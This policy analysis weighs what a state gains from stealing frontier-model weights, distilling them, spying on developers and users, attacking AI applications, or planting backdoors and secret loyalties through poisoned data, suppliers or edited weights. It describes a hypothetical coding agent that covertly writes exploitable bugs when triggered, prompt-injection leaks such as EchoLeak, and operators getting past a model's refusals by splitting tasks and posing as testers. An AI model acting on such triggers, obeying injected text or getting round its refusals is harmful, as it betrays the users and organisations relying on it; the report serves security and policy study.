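# Backdooring a frontier AI model or stealing its weights: what each is worth to a state attacker

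## What would a state be choosing between?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and many people now rely on them at work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a figure of 64% of US federal employees using AI at least several times a week. A foreign government that wants an advantage from these systems can steal a model, spy on the people around it, attack the software that uses it, or tamper with the model itself.

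A model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text, mostly gathered from the public web. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant or an agent, using smaller and mostly private datasets such as worked examples and human ratings of the model's answers. Programmers don't write the finished behaviour line by line, so nobody can check a model by reading it as they would source code. Banerjee and Aarne argue that this may make tampering with a model harder to catch than tampering with ordinary software.

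### The four options

One option is to copy the model's weights. A recent break-in at Fireworks AI illustrates the method, although the company runs models for other businesses and is not a frontier developer. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts in October 2026 and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. UNN names no culprit, so the case is not evidence of what states do.

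Weight theft is easy to confuse with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities and doesn't require access to the weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly sent millions of requests to American models, often through proxies that hid who was sending them.

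Spying on the developer or its users is the traditional option. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it. The announcement names no foreign sponsor. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors alleged in a later filing that the engineer was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and the link to a state remains an allegation. Users are also worth spying on, because an official's questions to a chatbot reveal a good deal about the official's work.

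An attack on an application targets the software around the model, including its connections to email and files, the document stores it searches, and the tools an agent may use. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the application reads, and the model follows them. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account this way. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats poisoned document stores and tools as a separate problem from a poisoned base model. If the fault lies in a document, removing the document fixes it, because the attack did not change the model.

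A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model and hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, appears in the model's input. The payload is what the model then does. ExecutiveGov describes a harmless experiment in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic used the word "sudo" as the trigger and gibberish as the payload.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is of no use to an intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a more ambitious hypothetical, set in 2028, when a few AI coding agents write nearly all new American software. Chinese operatives break into a developer's systems, learn what its data filters miss, and flood public code repositories with material that gets through. The developer's next coding agent, trained on that material, writes subtly exploitable bugs, but only when it detects signs of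 an American codebase. The developer takes nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly confirmed to have backdoored a frontier model. Microsoft researchers recently demonstrated a new way to plant a backdoor, but the company has not observed attackers using it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The lack of known cases may offer little reassurance, because a successful backdoor is one that nobody has found. Banerjee, in a shorter post on the same subject, similarly says that the most successful sabotage operations are the ones the public never hears of.

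The closest thing to a real case involves a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, but the accounts of it are hard to reconcile. Banerjee and Aarne write that he planted a way past the safety guardrails of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories. Banerjee's post instead describes an accident involving xAI's Grok 4, whose training data contained so many of Pliny's published tricks that a tag bearing his name was enough to switch off the guardrails. The post adds that Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. If the Grok account is right, it shows that public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model, but not that anyone can do so on purpose with a payload of their choosing.

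### Why theft and tampering are different harms

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they break. Stealing weights breaks confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret, while a backdoor breaks integrity, which means that nobody has altered a system without permission.

A state that steals a model's weights gains a capability it lacked. The developer loses exclusive control of the model, but the model still works and its users get the same answers as before. A state that successfully backdoors a model may gain no new capability of its own, but it has some influence over a model that other people run and trust. A backdoor therefore doesn't help a government that wants a strong coding model for its own engineers, and a stolen copy alone doesn't put flawed code inside another country's banks.

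The defences also differ. Controls that stop an enormous file from leaving a company's network do not stop poisoned text from arriving from the web. Banerjee and Aarne complain that confidentiality already has a framework, in RAND's work on security levels for model weights, while integrity has no equivalent. Their complaint is fair, although the two problems overlap where finished weights are stored. An intruder who reaches that storage can copy the weights with read permission and change them with write permission.

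### Making a model worse, or making it serve someone else

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse: less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. They think states are unlikely to attempt this while AI is not yet central to weapons development, and they expect developers to notice the damage in routine performance tests. In a post, Banerjee is a little less confident about detection, because some damage could hurt real work without lowering test scores, and the cause of a lower score may be hard to trace.

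Subversion makes the model advance the attacker's interests, and it has three grades. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. Because the slant appears everywhere, evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. There is also little evidence that anyone has created such a bias through pretraining data. The usual example is the Pravda network, roughly 150 pro-Russian websites that have published millions of articles written for AI web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that this material reaches training data and changes models. Chatbots do sometimes cite the sites, but mostly when answering narrow questions for which a web search finds little else.

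Basic backdoors are the middle grade. A model with one behaves normally until the trigger appears, then might write insecure code or drop its safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a military drone that works perfectly in tests but fails to engage any target with a certain visual mark. They think such backdoors are already technically feasible.

The most serious form of tampering is a sophisticated secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests without needing a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an adversary state among the actors such a model might serve. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the difference between a backdoor and such a loyalty depends mainly on the model's abilities. The same poisoned data that gives today's model a crude automatic response might give a more capable model something closer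 to a goal.

### Routes into the model

Poisoning public training data is the route that needs no inside access, because anyone can publish text or code where a developer is likely to collect it for pretraining. But the attacker cannot be sure that the material will survive the developer's filters, end up in the training set, or teach the model the intended behavior. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". The poison also enters before any post-training, which could then remove it. The operatives in the 2028 story avoid part of this problem only because they have already broken into the developer and studied its filters, so even their attack needs some inside access.

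Poisoning private post-training data generally requires inside access, through a recruited employee or a stolen account. That access also lets the attacker see the filters and design material to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text, since everyone expects web text to include malicious material, but they offer no measurements of company practice. Feedback from ordinary users is a partial exception to the need for inside access, because some developers train on it and anyone can be a user.

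An attacker can get round the developer's own defences by gaining access to a supplier, which may be less well protected. Contractors provide some of the data that companies train on, and many firms build products on models that others trained. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports an experiment by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which a backdoor planted in a supplier's model could survive a customer's later training on clean data. This matters most to businesses that adapt other people's models. A frontier developer that trains its own from scratch is more exposed through its data vendors and its hardware.

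The hardware risk is real, though the conditions are demanding. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* carries a CNN report on a demonstration by Eclypsium, a security firm. Its researchers changed a model's weights in the memory of the machine running it, which greatly raised the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack works only if the attacker has a foothold on the data centre's network and certain protections are off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections block the attack.

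The last route is to replace or edit the finished weights, which requires write access to the place where the developer or a customer keeps them. No precaution about training data protects against a swap, because the attacker has trained the substitute elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry about swaps but not much about direct edits, because they think crude changes to the weights leave obvious traces. The Microsoft demonstration weakens their case about edits. Help Net Security reports that the researchers planted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining, and that the model still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Detecting the backdoor reliably required comparing the weights with the originals. A developer can do that if it keeps signed copies, but Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if companies in a hurry skip such checks.

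### Five ways to compare the options

Reach is the number of people and systems that an operation can affect. Greater reach is not always more valuable, because a state may care about forty ministries and contractors and not at all about a hundred million students. A recorder in a conference room reaches very few people, but it may still be valuable if the state wants to hear what they say.

Deniability is different from attribution risk. Deniability is how plausibly the state can claim that it wasn't involved or that nothing deliberate happened. Attribution risk is the chance that the victim establishes who did it with enough confidence to act. A bug written by a backdoored coding agent looks like any other bug, so the state can very plausibly deny that it was deliberate. But if the state paid an engineer to insert the backdoor, investigators may still trace the payment back to the state.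 Banerjee and Aarne treat attribution as a main constraint on states, since exposure damages diplomatic relations and may provoke retaliation.

Delay is the time between the effort and the first benefit. A thief with suitable hardware can run stolen weights soon after copying them. Poisoned web text brings the attacker no benefit until a developer collects it, trains a model on it, releases the model and finds customers.

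The remaining measure is the chance that the operation succeeds. For a backdoor, the planted text must pass the filters, survive later training, meet its trigger inside a target that matters, and achieve something useful there before anyone notices. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an even chance of working. If those chances are independent, the whole operation works about 6% of the time.

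An attacker can't improve all five at once. Banerjee concedes that the backdoor in the 2028 story, which is triggered by American code in general, would fire so often that someone would quite plausibly catch it before release. A trigger made of one obscure phrase would be far easier to hide, but it would affect only codebases that contain the phrase. The state would have to insert the phrase itself, for instance in systems it has already penetrated.

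## What does a state gain by stealing the weights?

Weights are worth stealing because training a model costs much more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a thief could process a billion tokens for under $5,000. These figures are two years old, and an agent can use many tokens on one task, but a thief still avoids the larger cost of training.

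The value of stolen weights also depends on how much more the stolen model can do than the models the state could already run. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, and much of what people fear from a stolen model is already possible with one of those.

### What a copy allows

The clearest gain is being able to use a frontier model in private. A developer can watch what customers type into its service and close accounts it dislikes. Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's report, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that this monitoring no longer matters once a thief runs the model independently. An intelligence service could give a stolen model intercepted messages or draft war plans, which would be reckless to send to an American company, on a network with no outside connection. An open-weight model on the same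 network would keep that material just as secret, so the advantage of theft here is a more capable model.

A thief can also remove the model's refusals. Developers train their models to refuse requests such as help with biological weapons, and Nevo says that further training is known to undo this. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects thieves to make "helpful-only" versions for mass surveillance or weapons development. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model in the same way, so stealing a model for this purpose matters when it can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can.

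An open-weight model is a poor substitute for stolen weights if the state wants to study the developer's own model. With a copy, the state can try any number of inputs without risking an account ban, and it can see how the model's internal activations change, which an ordinary customer can't do. It might find wordings that get past the model's refusals, or prompt injections that an agent will follow, and these may also work on the version the developer is still selling. This knowledge becomes outdated when the developer retires that version.

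Banerjee sees the most value in stealing a model that nobody can buy yet. Developers may use a new model internally before they release it, and a thief who takes the weights during that period has something no customer has. An attacker can also get early access without stealing the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. But a company can cut off access to a model it runs, which it can't do with a stolen copy of the weights.

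### What a copy leaves out

A stolen model still needs chips to run on. A few hundred analysts don't need many, but serving millions of customers or running thousands of research agents at once takes a large data centre. Banerjee therefore argues that a state won't make money by selling access. He says Russia, for instance, lacks the hardware and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Even if the stolen model were better than anything on sale, he expects the developer would release its own copy and undercut the thief. He also considers a sale of the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but doubts they would be worth that much when open-weight models are close behind.

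The weights also come without the training data, the order of the training stages, or the many small improvements that made the training work. Banerjee says they reveal the model's architecture (the layout of its parts) and not much else. RAND thinks the architecture is hard to protect anyway, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, Banerjee says, a thief might get some secrets by asking the model. He also suspects that anyone skilled enough to reach the weights has already taken many of the research secrets, in which case much of the research benefit comes from ordinary espionage rather than from the weights.

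Stolen weights also go out of date as the developer improves its model, and the thief has to break in again to get each new version, possibly against better defences. Banerjee says an attacker might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many, because security is hard.

A stolen copy of the weights gives a state no power over the victim's customers. A state that wants that power can at most use the weights to prepare another attack.

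### Does a copy save months or years?

Banerjee and Nevo disagree about how much stolen weights are worth. Banerjee thinks they bring little money or research insight, and that the main gain would come from stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He describes his post as hastily written, so it is better read as a list of arguments than as a settled estimate. Nevo is more worried. When Rodriguez asked whether newer models would soon make a stolen one obsolete, Nevo agreed that this matters in a contest between countries, but said that theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise".

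Much of the disagreement comes down to the last few words of that quotation. Where would the thief have been otherwise?

Suppose, for illustration, that all models improve at the same steady pace, so we can describe any model by how many months it trails the best one on sale. A state whose own model is six months behind steals the best one. The copy's advantage over the state's own model starts at six months and shrinks by one month every month, reaching zero after six months. The total advantage over that period is the area of a triangle, 6 × 6 ÷ 2 = 18.

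If the state can download an open-weight model that is four months behind the stolen one, the advantage from theft starts at four months and is gone after four, for a total of 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8. The free model shortens the benefit by a third, from six months to four, and cuts its total by more than half, from 18 to 8. If the thief needs a month to get the copy running, the totals drop to 12.5 without the free model and 4.5 with it.

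The same sum works for an unreleased model. The table assumes that it is three months ahead of the best model on sale.

| Stolen model (illustrative) | Thief's best alternative | Months until the alternative catches up | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on sale | Its own, six months behind | 6 | 18 |
| Best model on sale | Open-weight, four months behind | 4 | 8 |
| Unreleased model | Its own, six months behind | 9 | 40.5 |
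| Unreleased model | Open-weight, four months behind | 7 | 24.5 |

When the alternative is an open-weight model, stealing the model three months before release triples the total. This supports Banerjee's emphasis on unreleased models. He also says such a theft may not be worth much unless the model accelerates research, which seems slightly too strict because a longer head start is useful for other work too.

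Nevo's "years" depends on stronger assumptions. For a state whose own programme is three years behind, a stolen model keeps its advantage for 36 months if the state has no alternative. If the state can download the open-weight model from the example, the advantage lasts four months, the same as for a much more advanced state. So theft saves years only if good open-weight models are unavailable or fall far behind the frontier. Either is possible, because the companies that publish strong models today could stop.

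The result depends heavily on the open-weight lag, which is only assumed to be four months. Banerjee reasons from a lag of "just a couple months", which would reduce the total in the example from 8 to 2. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* reports that Chinese models have rivalled American ones on certain measures after as little as a few weeks. But a model can match another on a public test and still be worse at a long hacking operation or a difficult piece of engineering, the jobs a state might steal a model for. A lag measured on tests may therefore understate what a thief gains.

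Theft has a different value in Banerjee's special case, a model that speeds up AI research, because developers with and without the model no longer progress at the same pace. He imagines an internal model that makes research five times faster. Taken literally, this means the developer makes five months of ordinary progress every month while a rival without the model makes one, so the gap grows by four months each month. A stolen copy could stop the gap from growing. Banerjee also thinks it would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. That seems less certain, because the developer has the same model, will soon have a better one, and may well have more chips to run it on. The thief would need some other advantage to overtake the developer.

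Nevo worries most about misuse, and he doesn't think the developer's next release makes much difference to that risk, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out. That is right from the defender's point of view, but the thief's extra benefit still ends when a free model can do the same thing. However, a state may need a dangerous capability only once, and four months could be long enough.

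### Copying the abilities through distillation

A state can get much of a model's capability through distillation, without stealing the weights. American companies and agencies published a series of accusations about distillation during 2026.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The companies concentrated on coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases,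 evidence from other firms.

OpenAI made similar complaints that month. *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, in Computer Weekly, quotes OpenAI's letter of 12 February to a congressional committee, which describes Chinese developers combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and further training in several stages. Google reported a smaller case, a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot by name in September.

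Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* covers a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between April and June 2026. Anthropic's September report put the figure at more than 151 million for May to July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The later figure shows that Anthropic's earlier safeguards hadn't ended the practice. The increase doesn't measure growth in Alibaba's activity, because the periods differ and Anthropic's detection may have improved in between.

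The US government took up the issue in April with a White House memorandum signed by the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum as referring to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In the joint advisory that followed in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI date the activity from at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also allege that one company, Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026.

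Distillation is probably not as good as having the weights, since a distiller learns from a sample of the model's answers, and the new model may do badly wherever the sample was thin. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios, of the White House, as saying that the foreign developers can't replicate the full capabilities of the American systems. His claim fits the technique better than the stronger one made by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who told Mint that China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models".

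A distiller can keep up with new models more easily than a thief can. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A thief would have had to break in again to get the new model. Distillation also improves a model that the distiller already understands and can keep developing.

Distillation has drawbacks too. The distiller still needs chips to train its model, and it depends on answers from a company that may have noticed the distillation. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise developers to send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, and to alter the answers in confirmed cases. A state that steals the weights doesn't have to worry about the developer lowering the quality of what it gets in these ways.

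The evidence for large-scale collection of model outputs is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence of how much distillation has helped China. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Just Security, writing before the advisory, supported a strong American response but conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one company. Later disclosures don't settle this because counts of exchanges don't show how much a model learned from them, and most of the counts come from companies that compete with the accused. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports.

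Sources also disagree about what distillation means for chip policy. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that wider distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can build on their rivals' abilities. Anthropic argues instead that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation.

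Better defences against distillation could make theft more attractive. In October, Anthropic claimed that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest, EconoTimes reports. This is the company's own early result, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers get round such measures by buying records of conversations that legitimate customers have already had. If the safeguards do work, and distillation has been helping leading Chinese models keep pace, those models, many of which are open-weight, would fall further behind. In the worked example, increasing the lag from four months to six raises the value of a stolen model from 8 to 18.

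### Simply using the model

For some purposes a state can use the model through an account, without stealing the weights or building an imitation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The operators got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm running defensive tests.

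This took much less effort than stealing the weights would have. The group used Anthropic's hardware and would have had access to the company's next model on release. A thief could have trained the model not to refuse, but the operators got past its refusals with prompts.

But Anthropic could see the work, so it investigated, closed the accounts, notified the affected organisations and publicly named the country it held responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, influence campaigns and surveillance. These are only the cases Anthropic caught, so they don't show how often a careful state user goes unnoticed. A stolen copy would protect a state from this kind of detection and disruption. A state that expects to run the same kind of operation for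 months, or that can't let anyone see its list of targets, therefore has a reason to want its own model. Whether it needs to steal one depends on how good the models it can download for free are.

### How hard is it to steal the weights?

RAND's report sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and skill, then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which group a developer could keep out. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 professionals who look for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state services, and SL5 their top-priority operations.

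The researchers built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond the first three groups but feasible for a capable state. The experts agreed less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do. RAND counts at least one leak of a top model, and arguably two, citing incidents involving Meta and Mistral. Several experts with national security backgrounds said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the absence of a well-known state theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

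Frontier developers are probably not secure against such a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3, though this is an outside judgement, not an audit result. The companies' own statements are roughly consistent with it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from August 2025, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that their security would stop extremists from stealing those models. Stopping extremists is much easier than stopping a foreign intelligence service. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* adds that the companies' published safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, which makes it hard for outsiders to check any security level a company might claim.

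Researchers have only recently begun to turn the description of the highest security level, SL5, into requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly hold off the world's most capable attackers. RAND's levels cover only theft. Its researchers left poisoned training data off their list of attacks because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights.

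## When are ordinary espionage or attacks on applications enough?

A state can learn a great deal from a foreign AI developer without accessing its models. The developer's employees know how they trained the last model, what they plan to try next, when they expect to release it and which government agencies want to buy it. They also know one another, so an intelligence service can learn from them who has access to what and who is unhappy or short of money. It can use this to recruit someone who later helps with theft or tampering. A serious attempt at a backdoor may well begin this way, as it did in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 story.

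### Training methods and the Ding case

Stolen training methods may stay useful for longer than any one set of weights, because a state can apply them to each new model it trains. They include which data to collect, how to label it, which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run. A state needs its own chips and researchers to use them, so they are worth most to a country that already has a serious AI programme.

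In the earlier worked example, a state that was six months behind and had no open-weight alternative got a total advantage of 18 from stealing the best model on sale. Suppose, again for illustration, that stolen methods cut the state's own lag from six months to five. The state would gain one month of advantage for each month the methods stayed useful, so they would have to stay useful for 18 months to match the weights. If they cut the lag by two months, nine months would be enough. But methods go out of date, and other companies may discover or publish the same ideas.

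Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole knowledge of this kind. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the systems around them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The department does not list model weights among the things he took. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, founded another, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

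A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

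AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal, and that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on Ding's start-up and four other Chinese firms. One of the four, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, denies investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

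The Ding case is good evidence of how much one employee with ordinary access can take, though it does not prove a Chinese state operation against Google. Nearly two years passed between the first uploads and the first indictment. The case also suggests that a state could plausibly deny this kind of theft, because an engineer stealing for a government may leave much the same evidence as one stealing for his own start-up. It is unclear how much the documents helped anyone in China.

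### What users reveal

Users are an easier source than the developer if the state wants to know what another government is thinking. An official who asks an assistant to summarise a draft treaty gives it the whole draft, and the follow-up questions show which clauses worry the ministry. A state can get these conversations by stealing the official's password or recruiting someone at the company that runs the assistant. It could perhaps also buy them, since distillers already buy records of legitimate customers' chats.

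None of this gives the state a better AI model, but a state that wants the draft treaty doesn't need one. A backdoor that leaked the draft would be a slow way to get the same document.

### Prompt injection in a workplace assistant

An assistant is most useful at work when it can read email, files and chat messages. That access also makes it attractive to spies, because one program can reach material they would otherwise have to collect from several systems.

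Prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged. It works because the model receives the user's request and the material it is meant to work on as one body of text, so it may mistake a line in an email for an instruction. Willison (2025) says the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

The security start-up Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to pass confidential material to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the vulnerable data could include everything Copilot had access to, such as chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity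 Dive that the default settings left most organisations at risk. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim needed about three months to reverse-engineer Copilot and find the flaw, EchoLeak. Aim told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and took five months in all. It made the final repair on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real organisation, so the case shows only that an attack was possible. Still, three months of work by a small company is a modest effort for a state that wants a ministry's files.

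Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. They reported it in June 2025, and the fix came in early August. An application attack like this can also be hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the data would have left from the agent's own servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network.

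The text that misleads an agent may also come from a service the agent is using. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company has promised to stop. This isn't evidence of a state operation, but a government with influence over such a provider could use the same method.

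Attackers cause real harm with a victim's own AI tools less often than demonstrations might suggest. *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT about an analysis by the security firm Kaspersky, cites Google's finding that malicious prompt injections in a large public archive of web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but reports few confirmed breaches. In the most extensive case it describes, attackers published malicious versions of a software package called Nx in August 2025. These versions used the AI coding agents already installed on victims' machines to search for passwords and keys. Some of the agents refused, but thousands of secrets leaked from hundreds of organisations.

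### A compromised package

Most applications rely on code that other people published, and an attacker who compromises one popular package reaches everyone who installs it. LiteLLM is a free package that connects applications to many AI services, so the machines that run it tend to hold the keys to those services.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials from the machines they were installed on. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's explanation that the attackers obtained the credentials for publishing new versions through a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used.

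Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, the public repository that distributed them, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads (*Incident Report*, 2026). The longer time is more plausible, because users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would produce only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

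LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March, six days after the attack, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Its users still had to find and replace their own stolen credentials. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The quick discovery was partly luck, since people noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*.

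One victim was Mercor, a company that produces training data for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, which Mercor hasn't confirmed. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* that AI developers worried less about the personal data than about their labelling rules, their criteria for choosing data and their training strategies. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. If the claims are true, an attack on a piece of connecting software exposed some of the training methods of four competing developers without a break-in at any of them.

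An analyst quoted by Clubic says the group behind the LiteLLM attack is clearly motivated by money, and nothing so far shows that a state directed the attack. But a state could use the same route.

LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October, after the company accidentally published a key in May and failed to cancel it. The malicious version stayed up for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

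### If the state already knows its target

Suppose a state wants to learn one foreign ministry's negotiating position, and the ministry uses an AI assistant that reads its email. The state can try prompt injection by sending a chosen official an email that contains instructions for the assistant, and it will soon see whether any information comes back. If none does, it can try a different message or official.

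A backdoor planted through training data would have to survive every step from the poisoned text to a trigger in the ministry's work. If no document arrives, the state may not know which step failed. An intruder who can replace the finished weights doesn't have to wait for training, but needs deep access to the developer or the ministry. Anyone with deep access to the ministry can probably take the document directly.

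| | Spying on people | Attack on an application | Backdoor in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | A chosen employee or official | One mailbox, or everyone who installs a package | Whoever uses the model and meets the trigger |
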